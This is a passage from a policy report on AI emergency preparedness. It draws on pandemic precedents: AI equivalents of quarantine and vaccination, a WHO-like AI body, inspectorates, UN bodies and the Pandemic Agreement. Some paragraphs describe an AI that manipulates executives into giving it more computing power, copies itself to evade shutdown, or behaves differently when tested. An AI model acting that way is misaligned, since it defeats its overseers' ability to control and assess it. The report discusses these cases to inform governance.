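An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. If a state stole an American model and a disaster followed, Washington would blame that state, which would deny it, and other governments might blame the company for poor security. Draft agreements would still save time, but they wouldn't make the two sides trust each other. The approach, which the report itself calls second-best, also needs a crisis that is bad enough to change minds but mild enough for governments to recover from.

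### What could take the place of vaccines and quarantine

Emergency plans and powers are of little use without measures that work. During an epidemic, health agencies can isolate the sick, quarantine their contacts, treat patients and vaccinate those still healthy. The table gives the nearest AI equivalents and a rough judgement of how well each would work in the two hardest situations.

| AI measure | Nearest health measure | Openly released weights | Fast loss of control |
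| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw the model | Isolating a patient | No, because copies remain | Only before the system has copied itself elsewhere |
| Patch the model | Treating a patient | Only for users who install the new version | Probably too slow |
| Patch the systems it could attack | Vaccination | Yes | Partly, and mainly if done beforehand |
| Cut off computing power | Quarantine | Partly, for users of large data centres | Yes, if providers act early and together |
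| Restore damaged services | Hospital care and recovery | Yes | Only once the attacks have stopped |

A developer can easily withdraw or patch a model that runs only on its own servers. In February 2024, for example, Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after complaints. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can release a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one will keep it. Governments can still discourage ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues recount that in early 2026 Chinese regulators restricted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies. Such restrictions may protect an office from an agent's errors, but they don't stop a criminal from running a copy at home.

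Protecting potential victims works better against open models, because the protection doesn't depend on who has the weights. A repaired flaw in a hospital's software stays repaired whichever model the attacker uses. But people have to install the repair, just as they have to take a vaccine. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The attack affected more than a third of the trusts that run England's health service and cost £92 million, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. If someone used an open model to make a pathogen, protection would come from vaccines and the rest of the public health system.

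Cutting off computing power is the most promising response to a loss of control, since an AI system can't run without hardware. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could suspend a system's access. This would work much less well if the system had spread to many providers or to countries that refused to cooperate. A shutdown would also stop services at any hospitals or power companies that relied on the same model or data centre, so operators need backups and staff who remember how to work without AI.

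A fast-moving emergency can outpace all of these measures. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and an independent researcher halted it that evening by registering a web address. A meeting of experts within 48 hours would have come too late. For events this fast, someone on duty needs the authority to switch a system off immediately and justify the decision afterwards. Shutting down a chatbot unnecessarily for an hour does little harm, but shutting down a system that dispatches ambulances could do serious harm, so the plan should list which systems the duty officer may stop without approval.

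The person with that authority should probably not always be a company executive. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the AI system makes a series of useful discoveries, wins the executives' trust and persuades them to give it more computing power, so the people who could shut it down don't want to. An official outside the company would be harder to win over, but only if that official had enough information to see the problem. If a system had already hidden copies of itself in many places, none of the measures in the table would reliably stop it.

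### Did preparedness scores predict COVID-19 deaths?

COVID-19 was a rare test of whether preparedness on paper helps in practice. In October 2019, two months before the first reports from Wuhan, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on prevention, detection, response, health care, compliance with international norms and general risks such as political instability. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

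Both then had high death tolls. Several studies in 2020 found that countries with high scores did not have fewer deaths. One study of wealthy OECD countries concluded that the index did not predict how well they responded. Another found that countries with higher scores had more reported cases and deaths.

Those studies used reported figures, which can mislead in two ways. COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. Those countries also tend to test more people and record deaths more reliably. To see how large the effect of age can be, suppose the virus infects 10% of people in each of two countries, and kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of the rest.

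- In the high-scoring country, 20% of people are over 65. Out of every 100,000 residents, 108 die. The country records 90% of its deaths, so it reports about 97.
- In the low-scoring country, 5% of people are over 65. Out of every 100,000 residents, about 35 die. The country records 30% of its deaths, so it reports about 10.

The high-scoring country reports more than nine times as many deaths per person, even though the virus spread equally in both.

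Later studies tried to correct for this, with mixed results. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, researchers estimated total infections and adjusted death rates for age and other factors, but still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and outcomes. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

In 2023 Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*. They compared each country's excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the normal level, including unrecorded COVID-19 deaths) with the number expected for its age structure. Countries with higher scores did better on this measure. Several of the researchers had helped to produce the index, and the study can't rule out that other features of high-scoring countries, such as wealth, explain part of the difference.

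The index probably captured something useful, since the 2023 study measures deaths more directly than the *Lancet* study, which relies more on modelled infections. It clearly didn't capture everything, because the United States did badly for a country with the top score. The index mainly recorded whether a country had laboratories, plans and laws, and said much less about whether leaders would use them or people would follow their leaders' advice.

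An index of AI preparedness could easily repeat this mistake if it checked whether a country has an AI emergency office. The White House pandemic office would pass that kind of check with two employees. Recording how long officials took to reach every major developer in the last drill would be more useful.

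## An international body for AI modelled on the WHO

A government can write plans and run drills by itself, but it can do little about an emergency that begins abroad if nobody warns it. The World Health Organization passes disease warnings between governments and helps the weaker ones respond. Politicians, scholars and at least one AI company have proposed a similar international body for AI.

### What the WHO can do, and what needs permission

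The WHO, founded in 1948, has less power than its constitution suggests by calling it the "directing and coordinating authority" on international health work. Its 193 member states meet each May to approve the budget and set priorities, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), a guide from an American health policy organisation.

Much of the WHO's work is setting standards, such as the International Classification of Diseases, which lets researchers compare causes of death across countries. It also gathers alerts about outbreaks and advises governments on how to respond. It gives poorer countries training, supplies and specialists, but doesn't generally pay for their health services.

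The WHO can't enter a country without permission, order a government to act, or fine it for refusing. A WHO-led team investigating the origin of COVID-19 reached Wuhan only in January 2021, about a year after the outbreak became public. One of its members later said that China had refused to hand over the raw data on 174 early patients.

The WHO has more leverage over vaccine makers. UN agencies such as UNICEF generally buy only vaccines that the WHO has checked, so manufacturers let its inspectors into their factories to win contracts. An AI body could get similar access if enough governments agreed to buy only models it had tested. This would probably work less well for AI, because a frontier developer has plenty of private customers, while the maker of a vaccine for poor countries may have few other buyers.

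### Who pays, and what the American withdrawal changed

Member states pay the WHO assessed contributions, which depend on each country's income and population. Governments, foundations and individuals also give voluntary contributions. In 2024–25 these came to $5.9 billion, or 83% of revenue, and donors often restrict them to particular activities. The WHO may be unable to spend money given for polio on an Ebola outbreak, for example. Member states have begun to raise their assessed contributions and want them to cover half of the budget by 2030.

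The United States used to pay 22% of all assessed contributions to the WHO, the maximum share. Its assessed and voluntary contributions together made up 15.6% of the WHO's revenue in 2022–23, more than any other donor's. President Trump ordered a withdrawal on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. In the order, he objected to the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of member states (Michigan Public, 2026). The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice, according to the US health department's *Fact Sheet* (HHS).

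The US left about $260 million in dues unpaid when it withdrew from the WHO, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026). The WHO has questioned whether a country can complete its withdrawal without paying what it owes. KFF reports that the WHO has cut almost 3,000 posts, 22% of its staff, since January 2025. Its budget for 2026–27 is $6.2 billion, 9% less than the previous one.

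The WHO also lost American expertise. US scientists joined the WHO delegation that visited China in February 2020, and US officials used to work at the agency's headquarters and regional offices. The Trump administration has since looked into bilateral agreements on outbreak information and a separate global detection system. Some American states are trying to work with the WHO directly.

An AI body with the same kind of funding would have the same weakness, and the most obvious donors to fill a gap would be AI companies. The WHO refuses money from tobacco companies. An AI body could similarly refuse to let AI developers pay its salaries, but it would still have to work with them, because it would need access to their models and probably their engineers. Charging each state according to the computing power on its territory would bring in steadier money, but the US would again be the largest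 payer and could still leave.

### Proposals for an AI body

The early proposals were modelled on nuclear regulation. In spring 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence" (Klein and Patrick, 2024). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The OpenAI founders wanted an authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. Soon afterwards The Elders, a group of former leaders, also asked for a system that drew on the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

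In a more recent TIME article, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed the risks of nuclear weapons and infectious disease before and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors. The nuclear and health precedents suggest very different institutions, because states gave the nuclear agency inspectors but gave the WHO mostly the right to make requests. Robinson has said elsewhere that voluntary promises aren't enough. After the 2024 Seoul summit, she called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in a statement published by The Elders.

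*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) divided the possible functions among four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, much as Gavi does for vaccines. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and resources for safety work. The WHO does some of what the first three would do, so copying it would mean giving one body several jobs that the paper assigned to separate institutions.

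There are good reasons to keep a research centre separate from an agency like the IAEA. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* points out that the two would need fundamentally different designs, and recommends that the UN compare the models more systematically. Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex" of several overlapping bodies rather than a single one. This would limit the damage if a large member left one of them, although in an emergency officials might not know which body to call.

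The table compares the main proposals with the WHO.

| Proposal | Functions like the WHO's | Powers beyond the WHO's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 (Klein and Patrick) | Safety standards | Inspections, compulsory audits, limits on use |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (*International Institutions for Advanced AI*) | Standards, help in applying them | Possibly compliance monitoring |
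| UN advisory body, 2024 (United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*) | Scientific panel, policy dialogue, standards exchange, training network, fund | None for now |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Völkerrechtsblog) | Common standards, technology transfer | Compliance monitoring under a treaty |
| International AI Agency (NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*) | Evidence, standards for testing and incident reports, help for regulators, a forum for sharing information on risks | None |

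The UN advisory body did not recommend creating an agency, but it thought one with powers to verify and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog suggested what powers it should have.

The agency in the last row, proposed in a July 2026 article from the National University of Singapore, is the closest to the WHO. It wouldn't license every model or act as a world government for AI. It could build on a network of government AI institutes that already develops shared testing methods. China wasn't a founding member of that network, so the new agency would start with contacts in only one of the two leading AI countries.

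### How an inspectorate differs

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has agreed to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, and install cameras and seals. If their measurements don't match the declaration, the IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two further sites, and the board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA couldn't prevent this, but it had warned other governments more than a decade earlier.

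A WHO-like body would find it much harder to give such a warning about AI. If a developer lost control of a model and the developer's government denied it, the body could only ask questions and publish its doubts, whereas an inspectorate could demand the logs. Other governments could draw conclusions from a refusal.

Copying the IAEA's rules wouldn't be enough, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, including the US and China, which choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI treaty with the same exemption would let the two countries that matter most decide what inspectors could see.

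The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a better precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds all its members equally, and OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants in the US and China as well as in smaller countries. Companies tolerate the visits because their governments agreed to them, but US law lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

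AI inspectors would also have a harder technical job. They could find a large data centre and perhaps measure how much computing power it used, but they would have to judge a model's abilities from capability tests, which may give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. An AI inspectorate would therefore be most reliable at checking facts that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as who has access to the weights or whether a company paused a training run when it said it would.

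### What the UN had set up by the end of 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two of the bodies its advisers had recommended. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise the evidence for governments without prescribing policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting.

The panel published its first report shortly before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, said in an interview that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI and wider access to it (Global Issues, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026).

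About 170 countries took part in the UN dialogue. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI co-led the discussions on safety. Two months later, in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they wrote that the scientists and the diplomats still work on separate tracks. They want a formal channel between the two before the next meeting, in May 2027. They also ask for a common baseline of safety rules drawn from existing codes, and a trust fund so that poorer countries can afford to attend.

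AI took up much of the UN's time in September. According to a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026).

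On 23 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke to the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," said Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree on common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control, and to work out how to verify what models can do. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The Security Council could in theory order states to act, but the US and China can each veto its resolutions.

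At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risk, with "independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says that international regulation seems to have little chance of happening.

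Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. One candidate wants AI regulated much like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The US and China can each veto candidates.

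The UN's AI bodies can assess evidence and hold meetings, but unlike the WHO, they have no network for urgent alerts, no emergency staff and no power to declare an emergency. If a developer lost control of a model, neither the panel nor the Dialogue would have a duty to act.

### The case against a new body

The US government opposes new global institutions for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that concern over controlling AI justifies neither a halt in development nor a new international institution. President Trump had rejected international control of AI the day before, while discussing the race with China. His administration prefers voluntary commitments, and in September American technology executives agreed to a code of conduct at a meeting with him.

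The opposition also has reasons other than winning a race. A body with 193 members would give most of its votes to countries with no frontier developer, and it might take years to agree on a test that would be out of date within months. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports that one speaker at a UN event in Geneva in July called agreement among that many states "almost impossible". A central store of information about dangerous models would also attract spies and thieves.

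The WHO's record gives some support to opponents of a similar body for AI. In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, Metzl says an AI equivalent of the WHO could be a historic achievement, but he points to the WHO's shortcomings and argues that nuclear controls have also failed in important ways. The US complaint about political influence at the WHO is partly fair, because the organisation depends on governments for information and access. But the remedy would be to give the WHO more independence and stronger powers, which the US also opposes.

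In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published in TIME in late 2025, the legal scholar Jon Truby reaches a similar conclusion about institutions for a different reason. He argues that governments already have the legal tools they need and only have to agree how to use them. The International Health Regulations provide a model for declaring an emergency, and nuclear accident treaties require rapid warnings. A telecommunications treaty removes barriers to emergency satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions give police forces contacts they can reach at any hour.

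Truby would combine these into a playbook under the UN. The playbook would define an AI emergency broadly enough to cover cases where officials only suspect AI involvement, since the first signs may look like an ordinary outage. Governments would name a global coordinator, agree on a severity scale and arrange to communicate by radio if the internet failed. Emergency measures would include slowing risky AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

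Chatham House adds that some organisations could prepare without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover shocks caused by AI. The UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents.

This approach is cheaper and faster than founding an agency, and it wouldn't prevent governments from founding one later. But Truby understates how much governments would still have to agree. No existing treaty clearly requires a state to tell others that a company has lost control of an AI system. The nuclear accident treaty that Truby cites was itself new law, which states adopted within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A copied AI model leaves no such trace abroad,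 so a duty to warn matters even more for AI. Truby's second article for TIME, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, also raises the question of who could legitimately speak for humanity in negotiations with such a system, which existing law doesn't obviously answer.

### Two countries and a few companies

Before the Geneva meeting, Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador and a co-chair of the Global Dialogue, pointed out that the leading AI developers are mostly in the US and China. If one of those companies lost control of an AI system, a reliable communication line between Washington and Beijing would help more at first than contact points in 190 other capitals.

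Reif, a former president of MIT, proposes starting with the US and China and later adding the G20 or the whole UN. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the US with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The US may accept at least part of this. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. So the US seems to object more to a global institution than to exchanging warnings.

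A direct line between two governments would leave out most possible victims, and victims sometimes notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did. An alert system therefore needs reports of harm from every country, as well as reports from the few governments that can question a frontier developer.

If the United States refused to join an AI body, the damage would be greater than its withdrawal has done to the WHO, because the body would have no official contact with the country that has most of the leading developers. Other governments could obtain some of the missing information by setting conditions for access to their markets. Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. A small country's threat would have little effect, but the EU already requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, and it could pass on what it learns to the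 body if its confidentiality rules allowed.

Market access gives governments much less influence over a model that a company uses only internally. A body without the US and China could test commercial and open-weight models, collect reports of harm, and train incident teams in countries that have none. This work would be worthwhile, especially for poorer countries. But the body would have to rely mainly on the company, a whistleblower or the press to warn it of a dangerous model that is still internal.

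## The WHO Pandemic Agreement as a model for an AI treaty

Governments can share AI warnings informally, but binding them to warn other countries or restrain their own developers would probably require a treaty. The WHO Pandemic Agreement is the latest attempt by most of the world's governments to write a treaty against a global disaster. As of December 2026, five years after they decided to write it, the agreement is still not open for signature.

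### From December 2021 to May 2027

In December 2021, two years into COVID-19, WHO member states agreed to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They set a deadline of May 2024 and missed it, largely because they disagreed about how to share vaccines, technology and samples of dangerous viruses. The World Health Assembly gave them another year.

By April 2025 the last obstacle was technology transfer. Some countries wanted companies to decide for themselves whether to share their know-how with manufacturers in poorer countries, while others wanted stronger obligations. On the final day delegates worked for more than 24 hours, according to the Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). Dawn reported that they settled the matter by adding that any transfer must be "mutually agreed". A committee of the Assembly approved the text on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions,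 according to LatestLY's *World Health Organisation adopts first global pandemic agreement*. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

Negotiators got that far partly by leaving the details of a key element, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), to be worked out later (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). Under PABS, countries would share pathogen samples and genetic sequences and get access to the resulting vaccines and medicines. The details will go into an annex, and the agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law.

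The annex was due in May 2026. Governments submitted 17 proposals in August 2025, and the officials steering the talks turned them into a seven-page draft. Over the next two meetings, delegations restored what they thought the draft had left out, and it grew to 37 pages. They missed the deadline and extended it to May 2027. After two weeks of talks in November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). If the Assembly adopts the annex on time, the agreement will take effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.

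### What the agreement requires

The agreement has 35 articles (WHO, 2025). It is a framework treaty, so the main text sets out general duties and creates a Conference of the Parties, where the states that join will fill in details through annexes and protocols.

Each state must have plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks. The plans must cover ten subjects, including the spread of disease from animals to people, laboratory safety and surveillance of unfamiliar pathogens. But this duty applies only "subject to the availability of resources" and in line with national law, so a government that spends little on prevention could easily argue that it is complying. Most of the other duties have similar limits.

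| Subject | What states must do | What weakens the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention and surveillance | Make and carry out national plans | Depends on resources and national circumstances |
| Technology transfer | Promote or encourage it | Both sides must agree to each transfer |
| Stockpiles in a pandemic emergency | Avoid holding far more than the country needs | "Should", where binding duties use "shall" |
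| Funding | Maintain or increase spending at home | "As necessary", and within available resources |
| Compliance | Report periodically to the other parties | The review mechanism is "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations |
| Disputes | Try to negotiate | Arbitration only if both sides agree to it |

The agreement is much more specific about sharing vaccines, treatments and tests. In a pandemic emergency, the higher of the two alarm levels in the amended IHR, each participating manufacturer must give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of these products as it makes them. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production, and the WHO can buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Manufacturers would accept this duty by signing contracts with the WHO.

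The WHO would receive doses only from participating manufacturers, so its supply would depend on which companies sign contracts. Suppose the world's factories make 100 million doses a month, and the companies with contracts make 60 million of them. The WHO would then get about 12 million doses a month, at least 6 million of them free. If every manufacturer took part, it would get 20 million.

These percentages don't apply to a PHEIC, the lower level of emergency, for which the annex only has to include "options" for access. Congo would have had no fixed share when the WHO declared a PHEIC over Ebola in May 2026, even if the agreement had been in force and a vaccine had existed.

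Article 22 protects national sovereignty by denying the WHO's staff any authority to change a country's laws or to make it close its borders, require vaccination or impose a lockdown.

Third World Resurgence, a magazine that takes the side of developing countries, objects that outside PABS, the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments. That description is fair. These commitments may still have some effect, because the WHO will publish each country's reports and outsiders can compare them. But they wouldn't force an unwilling government to do much, which helps explain why countries are fighting so hard over PABS, the only part with numbers in it.

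### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The idea of trading samples for vaccines comes from a dispute over bird flu. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of the H5N1 virus from the WHO's influenza network because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, companies that receive flu samples sign contracts promising something in return.

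COVID-19 strengthened the case for such a bargain. Many poorer countries shared samples quickly and then waited longest for vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme meant to supply those countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach one billion until January 2022.

In the PABS talks, about 100 low- and middle-income countries want binding contracts that guarantee them vaccines, medicines and tests. The Africa Group proposes a "federated" system in which samples and genetic data stay under the control of countries or regions. A manufacturer would have to accept the terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using the samples or data. Richer countries want open databases and flexible commitments because they fear that strict rules would slow research and discourage investment.

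The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament in September that the annex was "ideologically driven" and was holding the whole agreement hostage, and he objected to a "transactional approach" (Cullinan (2026), *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). A week later, Indonesia replied on behalf of a group of developing countries that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan (2026), *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues on legal grounds that because the agreement puts access and benefits "on an equal footing", the annex can't oblige states to share samples while letting companies choose whether to share benefits.

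The two sides also disagree about timing. Many countries, especially richer ones, want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, because scientists sometimes find such viruses in remote animal populations where they pose no immediate risk to people. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause a PHEIC but won't promise vaccines or medicines until there is a full pandemic emergency. One delegate from a developing country said that countries like theirs couldn't accept a duty to share unless they received benefits at the early stages. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and relies mostly on unnamed delegates.

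The influenza contracts suggest that even binding promises may deliver less than they appear to. The model contract asks vaccine makers to donate at least 10% of their pandemic production and reserve at least another 10%, though it lets them negotiate. Morich and colleagues report that many companies agreed to donate 8% and reserve 2%, half the model contract's minimum total. Some contracts also have confidential terms and broad clauses that excuse a company from its duties in extraordinary circumstances, which in certain cases include an influenza pandemic. Morich and colleagues recommend that the PABS contracts not allow a pandemic to count as such an excuse.

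The United States stopped taking part in the treaty talks in January 2025, and by January 2026 it had signed 15 agreements of its own that offer developing countries aid and commercial deals in return for samples and outbreak data. The medical charity MSF (2026) criticises these agreements for requiring countries to share pathogens without any concrete commitment to give them the resulting products. The agreements also weaken developing countries' position in the Geneva talks, because a company that can get a sample through the US government has less reason to sign a contract with the WHO.

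### Controlling sales instead of samples

Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, thinks countries are bargaining with the wrong asset. Its director, James Love, argues that control over samples gives them unreliable leverage (Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). In a pandemic the virus soon reaches every country, as the coronavirus did, and companies can then get it without using the PABS system. Contracts that restrict how scientists use and share data also make it harder to combine the data with other research.

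A company might design a vaccine with an AI model trained on millions of viral sequences. Love argues that nobody could then prove which sequence had contributed to the design, so a country couldn't show that the company owed it anything.

Love would move the obligation to the point of sale. A company would have to show that it had a contract with the WHO before it could register or sell a vaccine, treatment or test for the pandemic disease in a member country. This would apply wherever the company had obtained the virus. Manufacturers would find the obligation harder to avoid, because they can get samples elsewhere fairly easily but can't replace the European market.

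Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean Region in November, rejected the premise that companies will get the sequences anyway. Its delegate said that "availability somewhere is not the same" as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That's true early in an outbreak, when a few days' lead may be worth a lot to a vaccine maker. Love's argument is stronger once the virus has spread to many countries.

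A bigger problem with Love's plan is that it moves leverage from poor countries to rich ones. Most poor countries are small markets, so the rule would depend on governments such as those of the EU enforcing terms they are reluctant to accept. Love acknowledges that some countries don't want to enforce the rule, or don't trust others to do it. The threat might also fail when it was most needed, because few governments would turn away the only vaccine during a pandemic because its maker hadn't signed a contract. It would be more credible if companies had to sign long before the emergency.

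### What countries could trade in an AI treaty

Several writers on AI have proposed parts of a similar bargain. Aguirre, for example, suggests shutting unsafe companies out of markets, and the proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access. Love writes only about health products. The combined bargain, in which countries supply evidence or market access and get protection in return, is an inference from the PABS talks.

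The table compares who holds the main assets.

| Asset | Disease | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early evidence of a threat | The country where an outbreak begins, often a poorer one | Mainly developers, in their logs and test results, but sometimes victims in any country |
| Means of protection | Drug and vaccine companies, mostly in richer countries, China and India | Frontier developers, mostly in the US and China, and security companies |
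| Scarce equipment | Vaccine factories and their supplies | Advanced chips, which depend on American designers, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines |
| Customers | Every country, but a few rich markets bring in most of the money | Much the same |

A country hit by an AI incident could offer records of the attack, copies of malicious software and access for investigators. In return, it might want early warning of similar attacks, software fixes, help from the developer's engineers and use of the strongest models to look for flaws in its own systems.

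Some of these benefits would be much easier to share than vaccines. A dose given to Kenya is one that France can't use, but both countries can install the same software patch. Computing power and engineers' time are scarce, though, so the closest AI equivalent of the 20% rule would be for a treaty to require developers to reserve a share of their computing capacity for defenders during an emergency, partly free and partly at an affordable price.

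It is much less clear that countries without frontier developers have anything as valuable as a virus sample. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see from its logs what the model did, whatever country the victim is in. Evidence from victims is most valuable when the developer doesn't check its logs, as with some of the 2026 break-ins, or when other people run an open-weight model.

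Withholding evidence of an incident would also give a country little power over the AI developer. A vaccine maker wants the sample and loses money without it, but an AI company may be happy if nobody hears about its model's failure. The country would put more pressure on the developer by publishing the evidence or taking the company to court. Withholding the evidence would instead hurt other potential victims, so the country could offer it to them.

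A few countries have stronger leverage through the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands or Taiwan could slow frontier AI by withholding these exports far more than any country could slow a vaccine by withholding a sample. But both rely on the United States for their security, and Taiwan especially would be very unlikely to use this power against American wishes.

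Most other countries' best asset is access to their customers, and here Love's rule seems to transfer well. A country could let a company sell its frontier models only if the company had a contract with an international AI body that required it to report serious incidents and help in an emergency. These duties would apply without officials having to prove which model had caused which harm. The threat to block sales might even be more credible than with vaccines, because a country can usually do without one company's model when competitors offer similar ones. It would become less credible once hospitals and banks depended on that model.

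A developer might respond by leaving. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. A large bloc would be harder to leave than one small country, and the Africa Group shows that dozens of countries can hold a common position for years. But even a bloc would have little such leverage over a company that gave its model away.

### Postponing the hardest question

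Postponing the PABS annex allowed countries to adopt the main text of the Pandemic Agreement and settle the vaccine shares before the political mood changed. But countries cannot sign the agreement without the annex, so the postponement has also delayed everything they had already agreed, including the duties on prevention and surveillance.

Other treaties have avoided this. The UN climate convention took effect in 1994, more than three years before governments agreed on the emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol. Developing countries had a good reason not to accept the same order for pandemics, because once they were bound to share samples, richer countries would have had little reason to finish negotiating benefits. Speaking for the Africa Group, Algeria told the November meeting that countries wouldn't trust "a system of access by design and benefit by convenience".

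An AI treaty could be split into parts more easily than the Pandemic Agreement. A duty to warn other governments about stolen model weights or a loss of control would help nearly everyone, and it doesn't depend on settling who pays for what. Governments could open that part for signature first and negotiate benefit-sharing and limits on development separately. Chatham House has proposed preparing AI agreements in separate parts, though its reason is to have something ready for any crisis.

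The danger is that states with frontier developers would sign the easy part, a warning treaty, and ignore the rest. Countries without such developers would lose less than in the pandemic case, since a warning treaty would mostly oblige other countries to share information with them. But if the treaty made governments feel they had dealt with AI, it could reduce pressure to limit development.

Under the influenza framework, contract negotiations were delaying shipments of virus samples, so the WHO and its partners created an interim notice that lets a laboratory ship a sample while the contract is still being negotiated. A recipient that won't accept the obligations has to cancel its request. An AI treaty could similarly require governments to share urgent warnings and technical details immediately and negotiate the terms later.

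### A missing power and fears about sovereignty

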